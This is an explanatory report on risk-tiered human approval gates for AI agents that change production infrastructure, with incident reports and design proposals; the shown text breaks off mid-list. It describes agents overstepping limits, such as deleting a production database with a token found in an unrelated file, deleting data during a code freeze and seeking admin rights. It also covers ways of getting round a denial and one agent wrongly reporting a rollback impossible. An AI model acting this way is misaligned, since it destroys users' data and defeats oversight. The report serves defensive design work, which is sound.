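# Tiered human approval for AI agents that change production infrastructure, and how agents respond to denied requests

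## How approval gates and risk tiers work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. The model receives a goal and some context as text, and replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as "restart" and the name of a service. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs it and adds the output to the model's context. The loop then repeats. Cloud providers now sell agents for operations work. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent diagnoses faults in live systems and restarts, resizes or reconfigures them through the same command line that engineers use. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services up.) Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a competitor, AWS Ops Agent.

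An approval gate is a point in this loop where the harness holds a proposed action until a person or an automated system decides on it. Most of an operations agent's actions only read information, so holding every action would make little sense. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in Kubernetes clusters (Kubernetes runs applications across many machines), 60 to 72% of tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands. The agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before first attempting a repair. Designers therefore sort actions into risk tiers, treat all actions in a tier the same way, and put the gate only in front of the riskier tiers.

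### What makes a production change different

When a coding agent makes a mistake in a test copy, the mistake stays there until someone merges it. A mistake in production infrastructure, the live servers, databases, networks and permissions that users depend on, can affect those users immediately. One database may serve a dozen applications, so a change made for one task can affect people who have nothing to do with that task. Even a routine restart can interrupt service. Microsoft's sample approval request for restarting a web application includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Many changes are also hard to reverse. Unlike a deleted source file, which version control can restore in seconds, a deleted database can be recovered only if a backup exists somewhere the deletion did not reach.

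Operations engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much a change can damage if it goes wrong. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026), a proposal for automating repairs, includes blast radius and reversibility among its dimensions of risk. It argues that the bottleneck is now deciding whether a repair is safe enough to run, rather than generating a plausible one, so most repair pipelines still depend on manual approval or narrow rules. Refusing to act can also do harm, since a broken service stays broken while the request waits.

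### One request, from proposal to log

In an example from Microsoft, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a production service. The agent acknowledges the alert, investigates, and finds that memory use is at 94% and has been climbing for two hours, that nobody has deployed new code, and that a restart fixed a similar incident before. It proposes a restart.

The harness now has to assign a tier. In Azure, commands that read run at once, commands that write wait for approval if the agent is in Review mode, and commands that delete never run. Anthropic documents a finer procedure for its coding agent, Claude Code. The operator's own scripts ("hooks") check the call first and can deny it. Deny rules come next, then rules that require asking the user, then the session's general permission mode, then allow rules. Any call still undecided goes to a callback, the function through which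 an application asks its approver. Because of this order, a deny rule holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts. A call approved by an allow rule never reaches the callback, so any safety check a developer placed there doesn't run for that call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) reduces the general pattern to deny rules, allow rules, and a person who decides everything left over, including actions nobody foresaw.

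The restart is a write, so the harness holds it. OpenAI's developer guide describes the same pause, in which the model can still decide that an action is needed, but the run stops until someone approves or rejects it. The hold is useful only if it controls execution. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the action. It also matters which actions the gate covers. Azure's Review mode shows Approve and Deny buttons only for infrastructure operations, so the same agent can send an email or chat message without them.

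The approver in Microsoft's example gets a short card with the proposed action, the evidence for it and the two buttons, which only users with an administrator role for the agent may press. AWS's design guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, says a review request should contain more: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of impact and the history of what the agent has already run. AWS's own operations agent shows the exact operation, the target and the steps for rolling it back. Much of this material comes from the agent whose proposal is under review, so an approver who wants to check it independently has to inspect the system directly.

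Approvers can at least approve or deny a request, and some systems give them more options. Anthropic lets an approver change the arguments before the call runs, suggest an alternative, or give the agent an entirely new instruction. An approver can also choose to have an approval remembered, so that matching calls skip the prompt. That single decision effectively moves those future calls into a lower tier. The command that records a decision for AWS's agent has fields for a reason, single use and a time limit, so an organization can instead restrict an approval to one use or a set period.

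If nobody answers an approval request, Anthropic's callback can stay pending indefinitely. AWS treats an approval process without a timeout as a design error and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. The safe default for a deletion is to do nothing, but it is less obvious for a restart during an outage, because doing nothing leaves the service down.

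The model receives the result of either decision as text. After an approval, the agent restarts the service, reads the memory figure again (42%) and reports the incident resolved. After a denial, the model receives a message in place of the command's output. Anthropic advises developers to explain the refusal in that message, since the model may adjust its approach in response. If the approver writes nothing, OpenAI's development kit can use a default rejection text that gives no reason for the denial.

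The last element is the audit trail. Microsoft's list of logged fields covers the agent's identity, the exact operation, the time, the condition that prompted it and the outcome. AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the rationale and the time. Anyone reconstructing an incident would want both Microsoft's record of the action and AWS's record of the decision.

### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

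AWS's guidance has three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and they simply run. Notify actions are medium-risk and go ahead, but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need explicit human approval, so an action that nobody can undo belongs in this tier even if the likely damage is modest. Many systems add a fourth class of actions that never run, as Azure does with deletions.

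The placements below come from applying the two criteria, impact and reversibility, to five common operations.

| Action | Impact if it goes wrong | Can someone undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a log | None on the running service, though logs can contain private data | Nothing to undo | Autonomous |
| Restart one service | Short downtime for that service | Mostly; requests lost during the restart stay lost | Notify or approve |
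| Change a firewall rule | Anything from one broken connection to a network open to attackers | The rule, yes; an intrusion in the meantime, no | Approve |
| Run a schema migration (a change to a database's structure) | Every application that uses the database | An added column, easily; a dropped column, only from a backup | Approve |
| Delete a database volume (the disk that holds the data) | All data on the volume | Only from a backup kept elsewhere | Approve or never allow |

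The top and bottom rows are easy to classify, but designers disagree about restarts. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark similar to *SREGym* for agents that look after a system over a long period, lets an agent restart a service freely but counts each restart toward a score for risky intervention. For configuration changes, which are one class higher, the agent must first cite an incident it has already reported. Deleting a namespace, a whole section of a cluster, is forbidden. Microsoft, by contrast, requires approval for restarts. This choice greatly affects the approver's workload, because restarts made up 29 to 40% of all the changes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attempted in *SREGym*.

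A tool's name is not enough to determine a request's risk tier, as firewall rules show. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for vetting agents' changes to infrastructure, describes an agent that notices slow network traffic and proposes a new inbound rule to get around a blocked gateway. The design gives any firewall change a high score for blast radius. If the rule would admit traffic from the entire public internet, the request goes to both a set of automated validators and a person. AWS's agent could not run the equivalent command at all when a developer writing for the cloud consultancy Classmethod tested it in August 2026. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* reports that the command was unsupported.

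*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns risk tiers to calls based on both the tool and its arguments, so a bulk delete with a filter can fall in a different tier from one without. Tiers can also depend on the environment. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), the same change runs unattended in development but waits for approval in production.

The people or software making these distinctions can get them wrong. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents that browse the web, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible and scrolling never is. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so a language model judges each click. If the model misjudges a click as harmless, no person gets the chance to refuse it. Huang and Zhou see a trade-off in how finely a system classifies actions, because coarse classes block safe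 actions and fine ones mean the classifier needs constant upkeep.

### The older practice: change management and the two-person rule

IT departments sorted changes this way long before agents existed. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes three types of change, which Metro State University's *Change Enablement* summarizes. A standard change is routine, low-risk and authorized in advance. A normal change needs an assessment proportional to its risk and a decision by a designated authority. An emergency change is made as soon as possible to resolve a major incident.

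Stanford University IT's *Change Types* requires technical approval, business approval and the consent of a change advisory board for a normal change. A task can become a standard change only after it has gone through the normal process at least three to five times without problems, and staff must then follow a template without deviation. In an emergency, staff make the change first, and the formal record, review and approval follow.

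Microsoft recommends a similar path for its agent. Administrators should start in Review mode, watch its proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous operation for the patterns they consistently approve. The similarity is limited because Stanford pre-approves a fixed list of steps, whereas Microsoft's agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart one time and added capacity another. Microsoft presents this flexibility as an advantage over a script, but a month of sensible restarts is weak evidence that the agent will add capacity sensibly. Jarmak's proposal is closer to Stanford's practice. It would widen an agent's authority one step at a time within a defined class of actions, and a good record in one class would not count toward authority in another.

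Approval gates are also poorly suited to emergencies. Operations agents do most of their serious work during incidents, when people relax the requirement for prior approval. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but new incident response plans in its product default to autonomous mode.

Approval gates also derive from the two-person rule. The US standards agency NIST defines *dual authorization* as a system that requires the presence and actions of at least two authorized people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure. NIST's security controls apply this idea to privileged computer commands. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, advises organizations to weigh the risk of requiring dual authorization where safety demands an immediate response. An approval gate on an agent involves one person and one program, so it fulfills the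 rule's purpose only if the approver could spot a bad change without relying on the agent's account of it.

### How common runtime approval is

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent systems, 59 research papers and 26 plugins meant to make agents safer, as of April 2026. Runtime approval, their term for pausing an agent so that a human can decide, appeared in 15 of the 21 systems (71%). Only limits on which files, tools and networks an agent may access were more common, appearing in 16. Just 5 of the 59 papers and 4 of the 26 plugins proposed a mechanism for runtime approval.

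These figures come from public documentation and count the products that offer a feature, not the users who leave it on. Several of the products have a mode that skips approvals entirely. The sample is mostly coding and general-purpose agents, so the share among operations agents could differ. Prompts in the sample most often let the user allow or deny a request, with an option to remember the answer, and typically showed little more than the raw command. Wang and colleagues connect this design to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading.

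They also wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That has started to change, with two simulated approvers now in live use. Anthropic documents a mode in which a classifier model allows or blocks actions before they run, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that handles approvals in place of the Codex user.

### What an agent can do after a denial

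Suppose an approver refuses the firewall rule that would have opened a port to the whole internet. The agent still has a slow network and an unfinished task. It can respond in six ways:

- submit the identical rule again (an identical retry);
- submit the rule with different arguments, for example opening the port to a single office address;
- take a different action that its permissions allow, such as reading the gateway's logs to find out why it is blocked;
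- pursue the refused result by another route, for instance by running a script that opens the same port;
- ask a person what to do;
- stop and report that the task is unfinished.

Retrying an identical request is often right after a fault, where the harness permitted the action but the network dropped the connection. After a denial, it only asks the approver the same question again, and a tired approver may eventually say yes. An adjusted retry is harder to judge. Narrowing the rule to one address may be just what the approver wanted, but splitting the refused range in half and submitting each half separately would circumvent the refusal. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the approver objected to, and a bare "denied" does not include the reason.

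When a reviewer denies a request in OpenAI's Codex, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. It may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. If the reviewer times out, Codex reports this separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The harness also ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews.

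In a snapshot of internal use that OpenAI labels illustrative, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often Codex responds in each way, and the published categories don't include repeated requests or workarounds.

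## Incident reports: production changes made without effective approval

In the best-documented cases of agents damaging live systems, no approver ever received the harmful action for review. The agent's credentials let it make the change without anyone's consent, even where a written rule or review procedure was meant to prevent it. Nearly all the accounts come from parties with an interest in defending themselves, so the facts on which opposing parties agree deserve the most trust.

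### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, responded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts reproduce the same command.

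The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Investigating a mismatch means reading configuration, which belongs in the autonomous tier. According to Crane, the agent then decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. To do this it needed an API token, a credential that authorizes a program to give a service instructions, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task.

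Opening that file was also just a read, so a harness that checks each action separately would probably have allowed it, even though the token inside let the agent change production. A stricter scheme could put any file that holds credentials in a higher tier.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. He also says users can't restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disputes part of this, saying that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and that users can limit a project token to one environment. Crane's was an account token, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. But he doesn't describe any of the three as limited to one type of operation, so Crane's complaint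 about operations seems fair.

The agent then deleted the volume with a single web request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Deleting a volume belongs in the approve tier or among the actions that never run. Cursor's instructions to the model included a rule against destructive commands in git, the version control system, unless the user asked for them, but the harness did not enforce it. Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

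Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and a Plan Mode that limits the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane's post doesn't say which of these he had switched on. A commenter on Hacker News wrote that Crane had elsewhere described the agent as being in plan mode, but doubted that it was. If the agent was in plan mode, the gate failed; otherwise, Cursor may have had no gate in place. To recognize the deletion, a gate would have had to inspect the body of the request, because the command the harness received was a call to curl, a general-purpose program for sending web requests, and only the body showed that it would delete a volume.

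Deletions in Railway's dashboard needed confirmation and could be reversed for 48 hours, but deletions through its API ran immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window didn't apply to API deletions, which were permanent.

The deletion appeared to erase the backups too, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

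The data could be recovered. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups", and Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made backups look unavailable in the interface. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. The action was therefore reversible, but an approver reading Railway's documentation that day would have had good reason to class it as irreversible. The recovery also depended on how the agent had destroyed the data. When a different customer accidentally dropped data inside a database and asked for the same help, a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* called the two scenarios "very different", because PocketOS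 had lost a whole volume.

It is much less certain why the agent deleted the volume than how it did so. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Many headlines called this a confession. Live Science points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, so the answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

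### Would a confirmation step have helped?

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. Several commenters on Hacker News replied that an agent would answer "yes" to a confirmation prompt, or make whatever second call the API required, and that the remedy is narrower permissions. This is a good objection to a prompt that arrives through the same channel the agent uses, but it is weaker against Crane's proposal if the agent has no access to the phone or mailbox. Another commenter objected that requiring a person for every deletion would make it impossible to automate deletion, which is a real drawback for companies that create and discard test systems all day.

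Railway chose a delay instead, which requires no approval. Deletions through the API are now reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in the dashboard, and the company also delays deleting the backups. This makes deletion less severe, so it could reasonably be placed in a lower tier, and gives people two days to notice a mistake. The delay doesn't help with actions that take effect immediately and can't be undone, such as exposing private data.

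Railway also recommends that agents connect through its integration, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That seems too strong, because an agent that can run shell commands and finds an old token on the disk can still bypass the integration, which is roughly what happened at PocketOS.

### Two more deleted databases

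A developer lost a live database in July 2026 through a command that did not look like a deletion. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which draws on the developer's Reddit post, dates the loss to 28 July. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the production database of a personal website. Antipov's Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026) adds that the agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

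The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare versions of that structure. The comparison requires a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated instructions. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

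According to Antipov, no gate required manual confirmation here. Antipov recommends one for any command that changes a database's structure or deletes data, but it may well not have worked in this case. The command was "prisma migrate diff", and a diff normally just reports differences, so a system that assigns tiers by command name could easily have classed it as a harmless read. To see the danger, an approver would have had to recognize the database address in the command's arguments as the live one and know that Prisma empties any database it is given as a shadow.

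*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published on Prisma's blog two days after the loss, argued that such disasters are failures of tools rather than agents. The argument is somewhat persuasive in this case, because a tool that refused to use a populated database as a shadow database would have prevented the loss no matter who typed the command. It is less persuasive for PocketOS, where the agent explicitly requested a deletion that nobody had asked for.

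In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change the software, so every change had temporarily moved to the "never allow" tier. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to touch anything, but that instruction evidently did not stop the deletion.

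The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. An agent could presumably make the same mistake about whether an action is reversible when it requests approval.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's case differs from the others because a review procedure reportedly existed. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Such changes normally need approval from several people. According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS*, Kiro inherited its supervising engineer's permissions,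 which were broader than intended, so the change never triggered the sign-off.

Amazon confirmed a disruption in one of its 39 regions to a single service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor disputed the 13-hour figure or Kiro's reported decision to delete the environment. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false", though a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

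The two versions differ more on blame than on mechanism. In both, overly broad permissions let the change through. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that it also saw a gap in review. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that this remedy depends on the kind of staff Amazon has been laying off by the thousands.

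A second dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour outage that prevented shoppers from checking out. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's permission for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code.

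Internal documents complicate Amazon's denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* describes temporary two-person reviews of code changes for the most critical services, as part of a program covering about 335 systems. If that rule applies to all code, whether written by people or AI, Amazon could truthfully deny a rule aimed at AI while still tightening approval. The sign-off rule for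 AI-assisted changes therefore remains a press report that the company rejects.

Amazon connects only one of the retail incidents to AI, and an approval gate on an agent would not have caught it. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool proposed no action that a harness could hold for approval, and the engineer who might have caught the error carried it out.

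### Near misses at Anthropic

Refused actions are reported less often because a blocked change causes no outage to explain. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three such actions inside the company, all stopped by Claude Code's model-based check.

In one long session, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs applications. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs during training jobs. The check flagged the commands before they ran. On another occasion, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The check caught the mismatch.

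The second refusal came at an earlier stage than anything in the PocketOS case. Changing permissions is an action with its own risk tier, and refusing the change prevents any harm the new role could have done later. At PocketOS, a person had created the overpowered token long before the agent found it, without any check that its permissions matched its purpose.

Anthropic writes that in each case Claude then "either found a safer path on its own or checked in with the user". It doesn't specify which Claude did after the mass kill or the role assignment, or whether Claude first resubmitted the same command. The outcome is clearer in the third case, a data leak. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the check denied this and prompted the user for a decision.

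All three examples come from an announcement promoting the check, and the announcement includes no comparable internal cases that the check missed. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. In the PocketOS incident, an agent found a forgotten token and used it for something the token's creator never intended, and in the July loss, one wrong argument turned a comparison into a deletion. Anyone with a similar setup has reason to guard against these failures without waiting for statistics on how common they are.

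These cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, while sessions in which an agent restarted the right service or an approver refused a bad change got no press coverage. Nobody knows how many agents had similar access on the same days and did no harm.

They are also poor evidence about whether an approver would have refused the request. A token without deletion rights would have stopped the PocketOS request, because the API would have rejected it whatever anyone believed. A person's decision is harder to predict. If the agent really thought the volume belonged only to staging, its request for approval would probably have described it that way, and a busy founder might well have agreed.

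The deletions also don't show how the agents would have responded to a refusal, since no approver refused them. The closest evidence is how agents reacted to faults. At PocketOS, an agent encountered a credential mismatch, then searched for another credential and carried out a deletion. At Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a file after an upload failed. In both cases the agent changed its approach and chose something more dangerous than the step that had failed. An agent might respond quite differently to an explicit denial, and finding out requires experiments that deny its requests.

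## Design proposals: tying an approval to the action that runs

An approver decides based on a description of an action. A program carries out the action later, on a system that other people and programs have kept changing. In the incidents above, no approver saw the harmful action. But a gate can also fail after a proper review, if the action that runs differs from the one approved.

Take a request to drain a node called test-7. (A node is one machine in a Kubernetes cluster, and draining it moves its applications elsewhere and takes it out of service.) The on-call engineer sees that test-7 is a test machine and approves. Several things can still go wrong:

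- the agent presents the approval with the name of a production node instead;
- a colleague turns test-7 into a production machine without renaming it;
- the engineer withdraws the approval, but the drain runs anyway;
- the drain succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent sends the request again.

Mismatches like these have occurred in widely used products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, describing flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as arguments that the prompt did not display. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. For instance, OpenClaw would run an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents. Santos-Grueiro selected cases that had these mismatches,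 so they can't show how common the problem is.

A gate could prevent all such mismatches by refusing every action, but it would then block authorized actions too. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore reports both the probability that an action runs when the current state no longer authorizes it and the probability that it runs when the current state still does. A good design lowers the first without lowering the second.

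### Tiers that depend on the environment

*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a reference architecture for agents on Kubernetes, assumes an attacker may fully control the agent, so it places the essential controls outside the agent. The agent calls its tools through a gateway server. What happens to a call depends on the type of action and where it would take effect.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
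|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Propose (open a pull request, do a dry run) | Runs | Runs | Runs; a person reviews and merges the pull request |
| Act (change something) | Runs | Runs, with a notification | Waits for approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Refused |

The architecture pairs every tool that makes changes with one that only proposes them. Instead of changing the cluster directly, the agent can edit the cluster's configuration files and open a pull request. Once a person merges the request, separate software applies the new configuration. This already ties the approval closely to the change, because the reviewer merges the same text that the software applies. The previous version also remains available.

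For deletions in production, the refusal comes from the Kubernetes API server, which handles all changes to the cluster. The refusal therefore still applies if the agent finds a stolen token and bypasses the gateway, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token it had found. The sample rule covers less than the table suggests. It applies to two kinds of running application but not to the storage volume that holds a database's files, so an operator would need another rule to protect that volume.

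The sample gateway policy identifies production by a namespace whose name starts with "prod-". That rule doesn't work for the drain of test-7, because Kubernetes nodes don't belong to namespaces. An operator would have to mark production nodes in some other way, and anyone able to edit that mark could change the approval tier.

### Hashes, expiry and circuit breakers

When an action needs approval, the gateway suspends it and shows the approver who requested it, the reason, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which lists what the command would change without changing anything. The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments, a short value that changes if either of them changes. If the agent then swaps in the name of a production node, the hash no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply.

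If a colleague turns test-7 into a production machine after the request, the hash still matches because the tool and arguments are the same, so the drain can run. The dry-run diff doesn't show the change, since it describes the cluster at the time of the request. The hash also misses changes to a file that the approved command runs, because the arguments contain the file's name and not its contents. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) advises developers to bind the action that the system will consume, not just the approval record. In its controlled tests, five such controls prevented 60 effects that went beyond what someone had approved.

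Approvals in the architecture also expire, which limits how much the system can change between the approval and the action. The architecture doesn't specify a time limit, and choosing one is hard. If the limit is too short, approvals expire before the agent can act on them, and if it is too long, the approved action may no longer suit the system. *Approved Too Late* (2026), which studies systems that adjust themselves under a language model's supervision, points out that earlier work on checking actions doesn't estimate how long an approval stays valid as the system changes.

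Each agent and session also has a budget for tool calls, changes per period, model tokens and money. A circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated denials, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that triggered the alert. It is meant to catch cases such as an agent repeatedly restarting a service when the fault is in a database the service depends on. An approver looking at each restart separately might find every one reasonable.

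The denial trigger resembles Codex's limit of three consecutive denials, although the architecture specifies no number. A simple count has the drawback of treating an agent that narrows its request after each denial the same as one that repeats an identical request. But the architecture treats a burst of denials as a strong sign that someone has planted instructions in text the agent reads, and in that case stopping early makes sense whether or not the agent narrows its requests.

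The architecture's evaluation consists of a table of threats and controls and four attacks worked through on paper. It proposes measuring the number of approvals per incident and how long they take, but reports neither.

### KedgeFlow: permission that works once

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) distinguishes proof of who is calling from proof of approval. A login shows who sent a request, but not that anyone approved it or that its parameters still match what they approved. An agent tricked by text in a support ticket still has a genuine login, and it can write "approved=true" in its own request.

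Their design requires an independently signed permission, called a grant, for each exact action. The drain of test-7 would go as follows:

1. The agent submits a proposal that fixes the node's name and the version number it expects the node to have.
2. A controller outside the agent's control checks the proposal against policy and evidence, which can include a person's review, and issues a grant for that exact request.
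3. A gateway, which holds the credentials for the cluster so that the agent doesn't need them, verifies the caller and checks the request against the grant.
4. The gateway marks the grant as used in a shared database, checks that the policy is still current, and sends the drain.
5. The target compares the node's version number with the expected one and makes the change only if they match.

The version check stops the drain if a colleague has turned test-7 into a production machine, as long as that change updated the version number. The design also distinguishes a node from a later one created under the same name. The choice of version number matters because one that changes with every routine status update would cause many false blocks.

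He and Yu also assign each operation a level according to when and how the system enforces the condition. At Level A, the target checks the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step. At Level B, the system checks just before sending the request, so the node can still change in between. At Level C, the system only observes the effect afterwards.

If two tasks present the same grant at the same moment, the shared database lets only one succeed, whereas two gateways with separate records could each accept it. The database also helps when a reply is lost and the agent can't tell whether the action took effect. Draining an empty node again does little harm, but repeating a request to add five machines could leave the company with ten. KedgeFlow therefore marks the outcome as unknown and keeps the grant used up. Later queries can look for evidence of what happened, but they can't send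 the request again. The disadvantage is that a drain can use up its grant without ever happening, and the agent then needs a new grant, possibly during an outage.

He and Yu tested these mechanisms on a single workstation, with a mock target instead of a real cluster and a scripted program in place of the compromised agent. In 6,560 attempts to claim 82 single-use permissions, one attempt succeeded for each permission. When 32 calls presented the same grant at once, the target changed once. When the target made a change and then returned an error, the gateway refused the second request. Under a deliberately permissive policy, an undesirable drain passed every check and ran. The tests show that the bookkeeping is feasible, but not that it would reduce outages.

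### When someone withdraws an approval

A version check doesn't detect a withdrawn approval, because the node hasn't changed. KedgeFlow rechecks the current policy before sending a request, but its test implementation has no way to revoke a single grant.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change verify a complete and current justification when it makes the change. The justification includes a live approval, the facts the approval depended on, and a match with the exact action. The service has to check these together. Suppose the engineer approves the drain when test-7 is at version 7. The node then moves to version 8, and a colleague gives a second approval, for version 8, but later withdraws it. Separate checks for a live approval and for an approval that refers to version 8 can both pass, even though no live approval covers the node's current version.

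The check becomes harder when one service manages approvals and another manages nodes, since neither can lock the other's records. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation, which the node service uses up as it makes the change. A reservation can remain usable after the approval is withdrawn, but if it lasts for a period τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the node service can use it no later than τ + 2ε after issue. In tests, the checks added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

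Test results favor putting the final check in the service instead of relying on the agent to notice that an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested five models whose instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Notices clearly helped. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs without a notice, but in only 1 of 36 with one. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, went from 34 to 10. In 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol could have found the changed facts with its own tools, but it still went ahead in 8 of them.

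The same work includes coding tasks in which the service refused to publish to production because someone had withdrawn the approval. In 12 such runs with the three strongest models, the agent published to staging 11 times and stopped once. Publishing to staging did not circumvent the refusal, because the agent had separate permission for staging and its instructions named staging as the fallback.

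### Guarded Commits: keeping the evidence the approver saw

A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't record what she saw or which policy applied. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes approval a step in the workflow. Before an irreversible action, the system collects the evidence the policy requires and freezes a copy. The reviewer can approve, reject or edit the proposal. The system then records the decision and a reference to the frozen evidence in an append-only ledger.

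An adapter holds the only credential for the action and runs it only if four conditions hold:

- the workflow actually passed through the required approval step;
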